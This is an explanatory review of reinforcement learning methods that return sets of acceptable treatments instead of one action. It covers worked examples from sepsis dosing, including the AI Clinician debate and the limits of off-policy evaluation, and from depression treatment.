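# Returning several acceptable actions instead of one: alternatives to the single optimal action in high-stakes reinforcement learning

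## What a policy is, and the reasons for returning more than one action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much numerical reward as possible. It suits problems that involve a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made, such as playing a board game, moving a robot across a room, or adjusting a patient's treatment every few hours. The result is normally a policy, a rule that gives one action for every situation. A machine that carries out the action itself needs a single action. But when a doctor or pilot carries it out, or when a wrong action could do serious harm, some researchers have argued for something looser, such as a set of acceptable actions, a list of actions to avoid, or a rule that deliberately passes over the highest-scoring action.

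Most of the cases that follow come from medicine (sepsis, depression, schizophrenia, high blood pressure, trauma, fertility treatment and intensive care). The rest come from robot control, agents with imperfect objectives, and experiments in which people choose from a machine's shortlist.

### One patient, treated in steps

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning* uses one to model the treatment of Parkinson's patients over repeated doctor visits. The state is the patient's disease state at the current visit. The action is one of eight combinations of levodopa, a dopamine agonist and other Parkinson's drugs, ranging from no drugs to all of them. The reward is a penalty based on the patient's score on a standard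 rating of motor symptoms, where a higher score is worse.

Transition probabilities and a discount factor complete the model. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a symptom point at the next visit counts for 0.9 of a point today, and one at the visit after that counts for 0.81.

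The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the patient reached that state. The state must therefore include anything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* sorts patients into 750 clusters by their clinical measurements, adds two final states for survival and death, and divides the doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into five levels each. The model treats two patients in the same cluster as identical, even if a nurse could describe differences between them.

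Two quantities do most of the work from here on. V(s) is the expected total of discounted rewards from state s onward under some policy. Q(s,a) is the same total when the doctor takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible behaviour. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

V∗(s) = max over a of Q∗(s,a)

Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V∗(s′)

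Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, assuming that every later decision is the best one available.

Some invented numbers show the equation at work. Suppose that drug combination A brings the Parkinson's patient's score to 20 by the next visit, and combination B only to 24. A, however, leaves the patient with an even chance of a worse disease state, and B with a chance of one in ten. From the worse state, the best possible treatment still runs up a discounted total of 60 symptom points; from the better state, 40. The scores carry a minus sign because they are penalties:

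Q∗(s,A) = −20 + 0.9 × (0.5 × −60 + 0.5 × −40) = −65.0

Q∗(s,B) = −24 + 0.9 × (0.1 × −60 + 0.9 × −40) = −61.8

A gives the better result at the next visit, but B is the better choice.

### Why one action is enough in theory

Taking the action with the highest Q∗ in each state gives a single-action policy, and a classical result guarantees that no policy does better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, states the theorem for a process with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. There is always a policy that depends only on the present state, returns one action, and does as well as any other from every starting state, including policies that choose actions at random or use the whole history.

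Letting a policy depend on the past does not improve it, because under the Markov assumption the best achievable future from a state is the same however the patient reached it. Choosing actions at random does not improve it either, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the possible actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

The theorem guarantees that a best single-action policy exists, but there may be others. If two actions tie for the highest Q∗, the textbook's version breaks the tie "in some arbitrary manner". The theorem also doesn't establish how much worse the second-best action is, whether anyone can estimate Q∗ well enough to rank the actions, or whether the reward measures the right thing. The arguments for returning more than one action start from these gaps.

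### Three treatments with almost the same survival

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop RL*, a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Tang (2020) gave an example of three treatments with survival rates of 90.0%, 90.1% and 89.1%. One is expensive, one has side effects and one is invasive. A program that maximises survival returns only the treatment at 90.1%, whichever drawback it has. It doesn't show the doctor that another treatment would lead to just one more death per thousand patients. The treatment at 89.1% would lead to ten more deaths per thousand than the best, a risk that some patients might accept to avoid the drawbacks of the other two and others would not.

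Whether 89.1% counts as "nearly equal" to 90.1% depends on a margin that someone has to set. This margin, ε, is the largest fraction of the best value that can be given up to allow a choice of actions. At ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.99 × 90.1, or 89.2%, so only the treatments at 90.0% and 90.1% are acceptable. At ε = 0.02, the threshold falls to 88.3% and all three treatments are acceptable.

Such near-equality is the simplest reason for returning several actions, and it holds even if the model is perfect. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, a version of a 2011 journal article, point out that the difference between the top few treatments may be medically insignificant even when a planner can calculate it exactly. Researchers usually choose survival as the reward because it is a clear goal and easy to measure. Tang, Modi and colleagues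 (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the paper behind the talk, hypothesise that this choice makes many actions look alike even though they differ in other ways. For example, several doses of a drug may keep patients alive equally well, while the largest causes severe side effects.

A second reason is that the records may not show which action is better, even where one is. To detect the differences between Tang's percentages, a randomised trial would need about 1.4 million patients per group for 90.1% versus 90.0%, and about 15,000 per group for 90.1% versus 89.1%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions (80% power, 5% significance). The sepsis cohort that Tang and colleagues drew from hospital records has 20,940 patients, spread over many states and doses, and their treatments were not randomly assigned. Milani Fard and Pineau note that most reinforcement learning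 algorithms ignore this uncertainty and treat the estimated model as if it were the true one. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a single recommendation is somewhat arbitrary where outcomes are statistically indistinguishable or treatment has no effect.

These two reasons call for different sets. When actions are nearly equal in value, the designer can promise that every action in the set is good, so it matters little which one the doctor takes. When the data cannot show which action is best, the designer can promise only that the set very probably contains it. The set may also contain a poor action, and Milani Fard and Pineau say that this use of sets assumes a user who can pick out the best one. More data would shrink this second kind of set, but not a set of treatments whose values really are close.

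The remaining reason for returning more than one action is that the model leaves out some facts and preferences. The doctor may know something from the patient's medical record that the state doesn't include, and preferences about side effects or expense vary from patient to patient. In the schizophrenia case, Tang considered it impractical to include all of these concerns at training time, and hard to find a single reward that captures different people's goals.

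Returning a set only partly solves this problem, because the program still chooses the set using the incomplete reward. If the set includes only treatments within two points of the best survival rate, it excludes one that is five points worse, even when a patient would accept that loss to avoid an invasive treatment. The omitted concern can only affect the choice among actions that already score well on survival.

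Another argument for returning several actions concerns whether doctors will accept the system. In *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, Milani Fard and Pineau wrote that the usual kind of policy faces "a substantial barrier" to acceptance in medicine because it is highly prescriptive and leaves little room for the doctor's input. Their later, longer article extends the point to any setting in which a person carries out the action, such as a pilot who receives suggestions from an aircraft controller. This sounds plausible, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also worry that arbitrary recommendations undermine adoption and trust. But Milani Fard and Pineau present the claim as a premise and cite no study of physicians to support it. The claim is also independent of the other arguments, since doctors might reject a system whose single recommendation is clearly the best, or happily follow one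 that chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions.

### Sets, lotteries and rankings

A set-valued policy is a function that assigns each state a non-empty set of the actions available there. Milani Fard and Pineau called it a "non-deterministic policy", borrowing the adjective from the theory of computation. Tang and colleagues preferred "set-valued" because the function is deterministic, always giving the same set for the same state. One set-valued policy can include many single-action policies. With three permitted actions in each of ten states, it includes 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, of them.

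A stochastic policy also involves several actions, but it assigns each a probability and draws one at random. Its value is the average of the actions' values, weighted by those probabilities. A policy that drew Tang's three treatments with equal probability would give 89.7% survival. A set of the same three treatments has no single survival figure, because it does not specify who will choose or how. Milani Fard and Pineau make no assumptions about which action the user will execute; the choice might depend on the doctor's assessment, the patient's wishes or what the hospital has in stock. Survival under the set lies between 89.1% and 90.1%, and calculating a single number requires an assumption about how the user chooses. Milani Fard and Pineau use the worst-case value, which assumes that the user always picks the least valuable permitted action. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use a choice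 function, an explicit model of how a clinician picks from the set.

Tang and colleagues considered and rejected forming the set from a stochastic policy by keeping every action whose probability exceeds a threshold. The Q-values in such methods are calculated on the assumption that the policy will draw later actions with its own probabilities, which is not how a doctor decides. A probability threshold also cannot replace a margin on value, because a doctor cannot tell from an action's probability of 0.2 how much choosing it would reduce the patient's chance of survival.

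A ranked list orders actions by estimated value but does not show which ones are acceptable. A list of the top three always has three entries, even in a state where the second would be disastrous. A set of acceptable actions can shrink to one when one action stands out and grow to include all of them when the choice makes no difference, so its size is also informative. A program can display the set in ranked order, but the order would draw the user towards the first entry, which is undesirable if the data cannot support the differences in estimated value.

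### When one decision follows another

For a single decision, constructing a set of near-equal actions is simple in principle because no choice affects any other. One estimates the value of each action and keeps those within the margin, though the statistics can be hard. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations*, treat the task as a form of classification that takes a patient's characteristics and returns a set of alternative treatments.

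When decisions are made in sequence, it is not enough to compute Q∗ and keep every action with Q∗(s,a) ≥ (1 − ε)V∗(s) in each state. Under the Bellman equation, Q∗ gives the value of an action assuming that every later decision is the best available, but the set is meant to let the user take other actions later too.

Milani Fard and Pineau's shorter paper illustrates this with a five-state example. In each of the first two states, action a gives a reward of 0 and action b gives −3. In the third, a gives 100 and b gives 99. The other two states give no reward, and discounting is negligible. The best total is therefore 100, and with a margin of ε = 0.05, an acceptable total is at least 95. Checking each state separately, with optimal actions afterwards, gives b a value of 97 in the first two states and 99 in the third, so b is acceptable in all three. But a user who always takes b ends with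 99 − 3 − 3 = 93, which is below 95.

Permitting b in either the first and third states or the second and third repairs the example, and in both cases the worst possible total is 96. Combining the two solutions does not work, because their union is the set that gives 93. Permitting a deviation in one state therefore limits which deviations can be permitted in others.

Small losses can add up over a long treatment. Tang and colleagues' sepsis data cover 72 hours in four-hour steps, or eighteen decisions. If each decision gives up 1% of the value still attainable, and the only reward is survival at the end, about 83% (0.99^18) of the original value remains. Tang and colleagues warn that the simple recipe can admit arbitrarily bad actions when the horizon is long.

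They also examined treating every possible set as a single action and letting an ordinary algorithm learn which set is best. With 25 doses there are more than 33 million sets, but the bigger problem is that adding an action to a set can never raise its worst-case value and may lower it. An algorithm that maximises this value therefore falls back on the ordinary single-action policy. Because the model has no reward for offering a choice, the designer has to require it through the margin.

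Because the margin is a fraction of the best value, it only makes sense when values are not negative. For the Parkinson's patient above, whose best value was −61.8, a 5% margin would set the minimum acceptable value at −58.7, which even the best action would not reach.

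## Sepsis dosing: a system that recommends one dose

Sepsis is an infection so severe that the patient's organs begin to fail. Besides treating the infection, intensive-care doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors to keep blood flowing to the organs. Practice varies widely, and too much fluid can cause harm. General guidelines don't specify which doses suit a particular patient at a particular hour.

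In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues set out to learn sepsis treatment doses from hospital records. Their system, the AI Clinician, became the best-known application of reinforcement learning to sepsis. It returns one combination of doses for each patient state.

### From hospital records to a single dose

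The researchers built the system from 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a database of patients at a Boston teaching hospital. For each admission they extracted 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour steps covering up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted these four-hour snapshots into 750 states.

Each of the 25 actions pairs one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. For each treatment, the first level is no dose and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. The only reward comes at the end, and is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The discount factor is 0.99, so a late death counts almost as heavily as an early one.

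The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients in a given state moved to each other state after receiving a given dose. They dropped transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the system could recommend only doses that doctors used fairly often. They then applied policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates the value of every action under it, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The final policy keeps only the highest-valued dose in each state.

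The training set held 13,666 admissions averaging about 14 steps each, or roughly 200,000 decisions. With 750 states and 25 doses, that is an average of only about ten decisions for each combination of state and dose, and unusual combinations have far fewer.

The researchers then tested the AI Clinician on data from other hospitals, using a second database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients in eRI were on vasopressors 17% of the time, while the system would have recommended them 30% of the time.

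The main result was the estimated value of the two policies in eRI, on a scale from −100 to +100. The median was 56.9 (interquartile range 54.7 to 58.8) for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 (84.3 to 87.7) for the AI Clinician's. The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. Imperial College London announced the work in a news release by Wighton, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

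The finding about dose gaps is weak evidence because sicker patients tend to receive larger doses, which leaves more room for a large gap, and they die more often anyway. The researchers later pointed out another flaw. They had averaged the gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The case for the AI Clinician therefore depends mainly on the comparison between 84.5 and 56.9.

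### Estimating the value of a policy that no one has followed

No doctor had treated patients by the AI Clinician's policy, so the researchers had to use off-policy evaluation, which uses recorded decisions to estimate how a different policy would have performed. They used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to the outcomes of patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have recommended.

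Suppose that in some state doctors give a certain dose to one patient in five, and the new policy always gives it. Each patient who received that dose represents five patients under the new policy, and so gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Patients who received anything else get a weight of 0. The same calculation is repeated at the next step, and the two weights are multiplied. If a patient's second dose also matches the new policy, and doctors give that dose half the time, the patient's weight becomes 5 × 2 = 10.

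In symbols, with π₀ for the doctors' policy and π₁ for the new one, patient i has the weight

ρᵢ = product over all steps t of π₁(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ)

and the estimated value of the new policy is

V = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

where Gᵢ is the discounted reward that the patient's stay actually produced. Dividing by the sum of the weights, and not by the number of patients, makes this *weighted* importance sampling. It gives steadier estimates at the price of some bias in small samples.

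A single-action policy leaves few patients in this calculation because one disagreement during the stay sets a patient's weight to zero. If doctors and the policy agree 80% of the time, independently at each step, they agree on all fourteen steps for 0.8^14, or 4.4%, of patients. That would leave about 150 of the 3,417 MIMIC-III patients set aside for validation. If they agree half the time, the expected number is 0.2. A policy that permitted several doses in each state would match many more patients.

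Komorowski and colleagues kept every patient's weight above zero by "softening" the policy. For the evaluation only, they assumed the system would give its recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose the remaining 1%.

The gain is smaller than it looks, because nearly all the weight still goes to the few patients whose doses match the recommendation at almost every step. If the 1% is divided equally among the other 24 doses, each has a probability of about 0.0004. Compared with a match on an equally common dose, one mismatch therefore divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, and two divide it by more than five million. The estimate is also for a slightly different policy, which would depart from the recommendation at least once in about 13% of fourteen-step stays.

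Researchers measure this concentration of weight with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ ρᵢ)² / Σ ρᵢ²

If all patients have equal weight, the ESS is the number of patients. If one patient out of a hundred has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, the ESS is about 4, so the estimate is roughly as reliable as one from four patients.

The doctors' policy π₀ is itself an estimate, because no one recorded how likely a doctor was to choose each dose. Komorowski and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding the AI policy fixed and estimating π₀ from 500 clusterings of the training data. The lower confidence bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy in 66.4% of these runs. In the other third, the comparison did not clearly separate the two policies.

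### Recommending what doctors usually do

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) reasoned in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* that if only policies close to current practice can be evaluated, one might as well build the policy from current practice. They fitted decision trees that predict which treatment doctors will choose for a patient. The simplest version of their policy recommends the most common treatment among similar patients. It does not learn which treatment works best, but it removes some of the variation between doctors.

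Matsson and colleagues tested the idea on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using Komorowski and colleagues' code to prepare the data and the same 25 doses. They followed each patient for up to 24 hours and repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data. Survival again earned +100 and death −100, but without discounting, so each estimated value converts directly into a mortality rate. The mortality rates in the table come from applying this conversion to the averages they reported.

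| Policy | Estimated value | Implied mortality | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded treatment | 71.6 | 14% | 2,297 |
| Most common dose | 74.1 | 13% | 64.1 |
| Three most common doses, in the doctors' proportions | 75.1 | 12% | 628.9 |
| Of those three, the one with the best recorded outcome | 85.3 | 7% | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 86.0 | 7% | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 5% | 1.7 |
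| A dose picked at random | 97.9 | 1% | 1.6 |

The random policy has the best estimated result, which implies that choosing doses at random would cut sepsis deaths by more than 90%. This implausible estimate comes from an effective sample size of only one or two patients, who usually survived because about 86% of all patients did. The random policy's interquartile range, from 59.7 to 99.6, also shows how unstable the estimate is. Deep Q-learning has almost the same effective sample size, so its estimated mortality of 5% is hardly more reliable.

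The AI Clinician's score looks similar. Its discount factor is 0.99, so a patient who survives contributes about 88 points after fourteen steps and 84 after the full eighteen. A policy under which nobody died would score in the mid to high eighties for stays of that length. The AI Clinician scored 84.5, very close to that ceiling, although 16.4% of the patients actually died in hospital. Better dosing of two drugs is unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, and Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote about the lives that a small percentage reduction in mortality would save. A more likely explanation for the high score is that the patients with the largest weights were mostly survivors.

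The table also helps separate the effect of returning one action from the effect of departing from what doctors usually do. The policy in the third row draws from the three most common doses and has an effective sample size of 629. The policy in the fourth row considers the same three doses, but always choosing the one with the best recorded outcome reduces the effective sample size to 7. A single-action policy is easier to evaluate when doctors already tend to choose that action. Always giving the most common dose, for example, has an effective sample size of 64, several times that of any of the four reinforcement learning policies that Matsson and colleagues tested.

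Recommending the most common dose is easier to evaluate, but the evaluation did not show that it is better than what doctors do now. Its estimated value is 74.1, with an interquartile range of 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' 71.6. The result was clearer in rheumatoid arthritis, the other disease in the paper, where doctors often keep patients on the same drug from visit to visit. The three-dose version is close to a set-valued policy because a doctor must choose among the three doses. However, it selects doses by how often doctors give them, so a treatment that doctors commonly and wrongly give will stay on the list. It also has the usual weakness of a fixed-length list.

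### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter et al., 2019) criticized the system within months of its publication. Its most telling example was a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. This policy scored higher than the doctors in most runs when evaluated by weighted importance sampling.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only patients who received neither drug, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. If it favoured untreated patients, it would mostly recommend no treatment.

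This answers the charge that the AI Clinician is effectively the zero-drug policy, but it also concedes that the method can rate a policy highly because it matches healthier patients. Patients who match the AI Clinician throughout their stay might also be healthier than others in the same states, in ways that the 48 variables miss, and the comparison with the zero-drug policy doesn't rule this out.

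Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the model's transition probabilities were accurate. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This close agreement concerns the doses that doctors usually gave, but the AI Clinician's recommendations depend more heavily on rarer doses, for which the data contain the fewest examples.

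According to the reply, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation in 513 of the 750 states. The reply cites this as reassurance that the system does not suggest treatments that doctors almost never use. In the other 237 states, at most 5% of decisions matched. Each match in those states multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 or more, so a few patients come to dominate the estimate.

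The system also recommended vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure, which Jeter and colleagues considered potentially harmful. Komorowski and colleagues replied that doctors have no settled view on when to start these drugs, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier use improved the control of shock. They accepted that the system might have learned some wrong decisions, and stressed that it was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

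They also raised two objections to the critics' own experiment, in which Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. The first was that this excluded some of the hardest decisions, those about whether to start a drug at all. The second was that no one could judge the AI Clinician from another model's advice on one patient. Both objections are fair, but neither affects the problem with the zero-drug policy.

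Omer Gottesman is acknowledged in the 2018 *Nature Medicine* paper for help with its methods, and his group published a paper the same year on evaluating reinforcement learning with health records. Matsson and colleagues cite the group's paper for the rule that a new policy must stay close to current practice for its evaluation to be reliable. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal of the AI Clinician team helped write the guidelines that followed in 2019, which others use to judge the AI Clinician, the best-known system.

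Many of these criticisms would apply to any policy learned from the same records, including one that returned a set of doses. The most serious is confounding, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records don't contain, and those reasons also affect who survives. For example, when doctors judge that a patient is beyond saving, they may stop the vasopressors, and the patient dies soon afterwards. An algorithm could attribute the death to stopping the drug, so Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who fitted this pattern. Less drastic judgements of the same kind remain in the data, and offering three doses instead of one doesn't correct the errors they cause in the estimated values. Nor does it fix problems with the choice of reward, the coarse four-hour steps, or the exclusion of 331 of the 459 intensive care units in eRI for insufficient data.

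Returning a single action also reduces the overlap with recorded treatment, as Matsson and colleagues' figures show, and hides how close the alternatives were. With about ten recorded decisions per state and dose, the top dose in many states may rank first by chance. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues hoped that the system would "narrow down the range of possible actions to a more rational set of choices". A set-valued policy would do this directly, and Tang and colleagues later built one from the same database.

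### A 78% reduction in estimated mortality

Researchers still develop methods that recommend one pair of doses. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and let the doses vary continuously. Their policy earns reward for reducing a standard organ-failure score, subject to limits on oxygen saturation and urine output. A "guardian" penalises policies that lead to combinations of patient condition and dose unlike those in the records.

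The policy agreed with doctors' decisions 55% of the time with the guardian and almost never without it. Yan and colleagues reported an estimated mortality of 1.38% for the guarded policy, compared with 6.32% for standard care, a reduction of 78%.

This estimate avoids the vanishing weights of importance sampling but depends on a simulator, which predicts what happens to a patient after a given dose by using what happened next to similar patients in the records. Yan and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator of this type and evaluated it with the same technique. If the simulator overestimates the benefit of some treatment, the policy can learn to exploit the error, and the evaluation may then count the error as lives saved. The guardian limits the problem by keeping the policy near recorded cases, but it cannot remove confounding from those cases. The 6.32% mortality given for standard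 care is also puzzlingly low. Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis patients in the same database had a mortality of 7.4% in intensive care, 11.3% in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days. The two groups of patients are not identical, but the gap is a reason not to read 1.38% as a forecast of how many patients would die.

### From the records to the bedside

Even an accurate estimate would apply only if doctors followed every recommendation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, used the AI Clinician as its underlying model. It cites a projection that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. But it notes that recommendations matter only if clinicians act on them, and asks whether doctors with such a system would do better than doctors without one.

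The title names more responses than accepting or rejecting the advice. A sepsis recommendation has two parts, so a doctor might accept the vasopressor dose but give less fluid. A doctor might also wait an hour and look at the patient again. A system that displays only its top dose doesn't help with these adjustments. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is about less visible ways that advice may affect decisions.

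Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that importance sampling on old records cannot estimate the value of the policy patients would receive if doctors used such a system. Doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so that policy depends on both the doctor and the system, and no doctor in the records had seen the system's advice.

Zhao's review arranges the evidence for a medical system in six levels. From lowest to highest, they are a sensible formulation of the problem, checks on whether the data can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests under changed conditions, prospective study, and monitoring after deployment. Prospective study can begin with a silent trial, where the system runs on current patients but nobody sees its advice, and go on to a controlled trial. The published results for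 the AI Clinician and for Yan and colleagues' policy are estimates from past records, though the AI Clinician's test on a second database goes some way towards a stress test. Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials in 2018, but eight years later Zhao still describes prospective evaluations as scarce in healthcare reinforcement learning generally.

The ladder is Zhao's own proposal, based on a selective reading of the literature. Zhao accepts that retrospective studies can identify promising treatments and rule out policies with poor support before any patient is exposed to them, but argues that researchers who calculate uncertainty should also decide what the system will do about it. When the evidence for one dose is weak, the system could defer to the doctor, ask for more information, or restrict the choice to a smaller set of actions.

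## Depression: sets of treatments with a worst-case guarantee

In 2008, ten years before the AI Clinician appeared, Milani Fard and Pineau published a method for offering doctors a choice of treatments while limiting how much a patient could lose from that choice. They expanded it in a 2011 journal article. Both papers applied the method to data from a large trial of depression treatments. Many people with depression try several treatments before one works, so treating it also involves repeated decisions.

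Zhao suggested restricting the choice when evidence is weak, but Milani Fard and Pineau treated the estimated values as correct and looked for actions with nearly equal values.

### The worst-case value

With Π(s) for the set of actions permitted in state s, Milani Fard and Pineau define the worst-case value as follows:

QΠ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) VΠ(s′)

VΠ(s) = min over a in Π(s) of QΠ(s,a)

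The only change from the Bellman equation is that a minimum over the permitted actions replaces the maximum over all actions. "Worst" refers to the choice of treatment, so no series of permitted choices has an expected total lower than VΠ. An unlucky patient can still do worse than VΠ, because the sum averages over everything that might happen to the patient after each treatment.

A set-valued policy is acceptable, or "ε-optimal", if

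VΠ(s) ≥ (1 − ε)V∗(s) for every state s

The condition applies to every state, including those that few patients reach. If it applied only to the first decision, the policy could permit very poor treatments in rare states, because those states contribute so little to the average.

Existing algorithms can calculate the worst-case value once the forbidden actions are removed and the sign of every reward is reversed. Maximizing the total reversed reward minimizes the total original reward, so the solution picks the least valuable permitted action at every step. Its value, with the sign changed back, is VΠ. In effect, the solution is the best strategy for a user who wants to do as much harm as the policy allows. Such decision problems are quick to solve, so checking a proposed policy is easy, but finding a good one is much harder.

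### An example with two decisions

Suppose treatment consists of two decisions, and rewards are added without discounting. Every action in state 1 leads to state 2, where any action ends treatment. The best total reward is 100, and the margin ε is 0.05.

| State | Action | Reward | Q∗ | Minimum at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | b | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| 1 | c | 47.2 | 97.2 | 95 |
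| 2 | a | 50 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 2 | b | 48 | 48 | 47.5 |

All five actions have a Q∗ above the minimum, so a designer who applied the threshold to each action separately would permit all of them. But a user who takes b both times collects only 46 + 48 = 94. In the negated problem, the same two actions earn −46 and −48, for a total of −94, which is the highest available.

Tang and colleagues showed that if every permitted action falls at most a fixed δ points short of the best Q∗ in its state, the total loss can reach δ/(1 − γ). With the discount factor of 0.99 common in sepsis studies, that is a hundred times δ. A designer can avoid this by dividing the total allowance among the decisions in advance. In the example, each of the two decisions would get 2.5 of the five points, which permits only a in state 1 and both a and b in state 2.

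Milani Fard and Pineau's "conservative" policy arrives at the same sets by another route. It assumes that later choices will use up the whole margin, and permits an action only if it is acceptable even then:

r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)(1 − ε)V∗(s′) ≥ (1 − ε)V∗(s)

In state 1, the discounted future value is 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. Adding this to each action's reward gives 97.5 for a, 94.7 for c and 93.5 for b, so only a reaches 95. State 2 has no future value to discount, and both its actions pass.

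The conservative policy is unique and quick to compute, but its worst total is 98, so it leaves much of the margin unused. The margin goes unused because the condition, when rearranged, lets an action fall short of the best by at most ε/(1 − ε) times its own immediate reward. If the only reward comes at the end of treatment, as with survival in sepsis, then at every earlier decision the conservative policy permits only actions that tie for best.

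Two larger policies also satisfy the guarantee.

| Permitted in state 1 | Permitted in state 2 | Worst total |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | 98 |
| a, c | a, b | 95.2 |
| a, b, c | a | 96 |
| a, b, c | a, b | 94 |

Neither policy in the middle rows can include another action without falling to 94. Milani Fard and Pineau call such a policy non-augmentable. Combining the two policies breaks the guarantee, as the last row shows, so the designer must choose between giving the user a third option now and a second option later.

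### Searching for the largest policy

Milani Fard and Pineau measure a policy's size by the total number of actions it permits across all states, and look for the largest policy that meets the guarantee. They also propose other goals, such as maximizing the gap between the worst permitted action and the best forbidden one, but leave the algorithms for these to future work.

One of their two methods is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each state there is an ordinary unknown V(s), and for each state and action there is a switch Π(s,a), equal to 1 if the policy permits the action and 0 if it does not. The solution must satisfy three conditions:

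V(s) ≥ (1 − ε)V∗(s) for every s

Σ over a of Π(s,a) > 0 for every s

V(s) ≤ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + Vmax(1 − Π(s,a)) for every s and a

The first condition is the guarantee, the second requires at least one permitted action in each state, and the third ties V to the permitted actions. When an action's switch is on, the last term in the third condition disappears, so V(s) cannot exceed that action's value. V(s) therefore cannot exceed the lowest value among the permitted actions. When the switch is off, the large constant Vmax keeps the condition from restricting V(s).

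The program maximises the number of switches that are on and uses worst-case values only to break ties. Both of the larger policies in the example permit four actions, so the program would choose {a, b, c} followed by {a}, which has the better worst total. Milani Fard and Pineau also mention maximising the sum of the logarithms of the set sizes, which spreads choice more evenly and would favour {a, c} followed by {a, b}.

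The computation this method requires grows exponentially, because each additional switch doubles the number of possible policies. The depression problem has 304 switches, or about 10^91 combinations, and Milani Fard and Pineau found it intractable as an integer program. They suspected the problem is NP-complete, which would make a fast exact method very unlikely, but had no proof.

Their other method is a search that starts from the conservative policy and adds one action at a time. It checks each new policy by solving the negated problem, and backtracks when the worst-case value falls too low. An extra action can never raise the worst-case value, so if a policy breaks the guarantee, every larger policy that contains it does too, and the search can skip them all.

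The running time grows roughly as (|S||A|)^d, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and d is the number of actions that the largest policy adds to the conservative one. This is still exponential in the worst case, but d is small when ε is small. In tests on small random problems, the search time grew more slowly with problem size than the integer program's did, but it rose with ε, while the integer program's time hardly changed.

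The search can also miss non-augmentable policies if it starts from the conservative policy. Milani Fard and Pineau state that every non-augmentable policy includes the conservative one, but the two-decision example contradicts this. The policy {a, b, c} followed by {a} is non-augmentable, yet it excludes b in state 2, which the conservative policy permits. A search that starts with b permitted in state 2 can never reach that policy.

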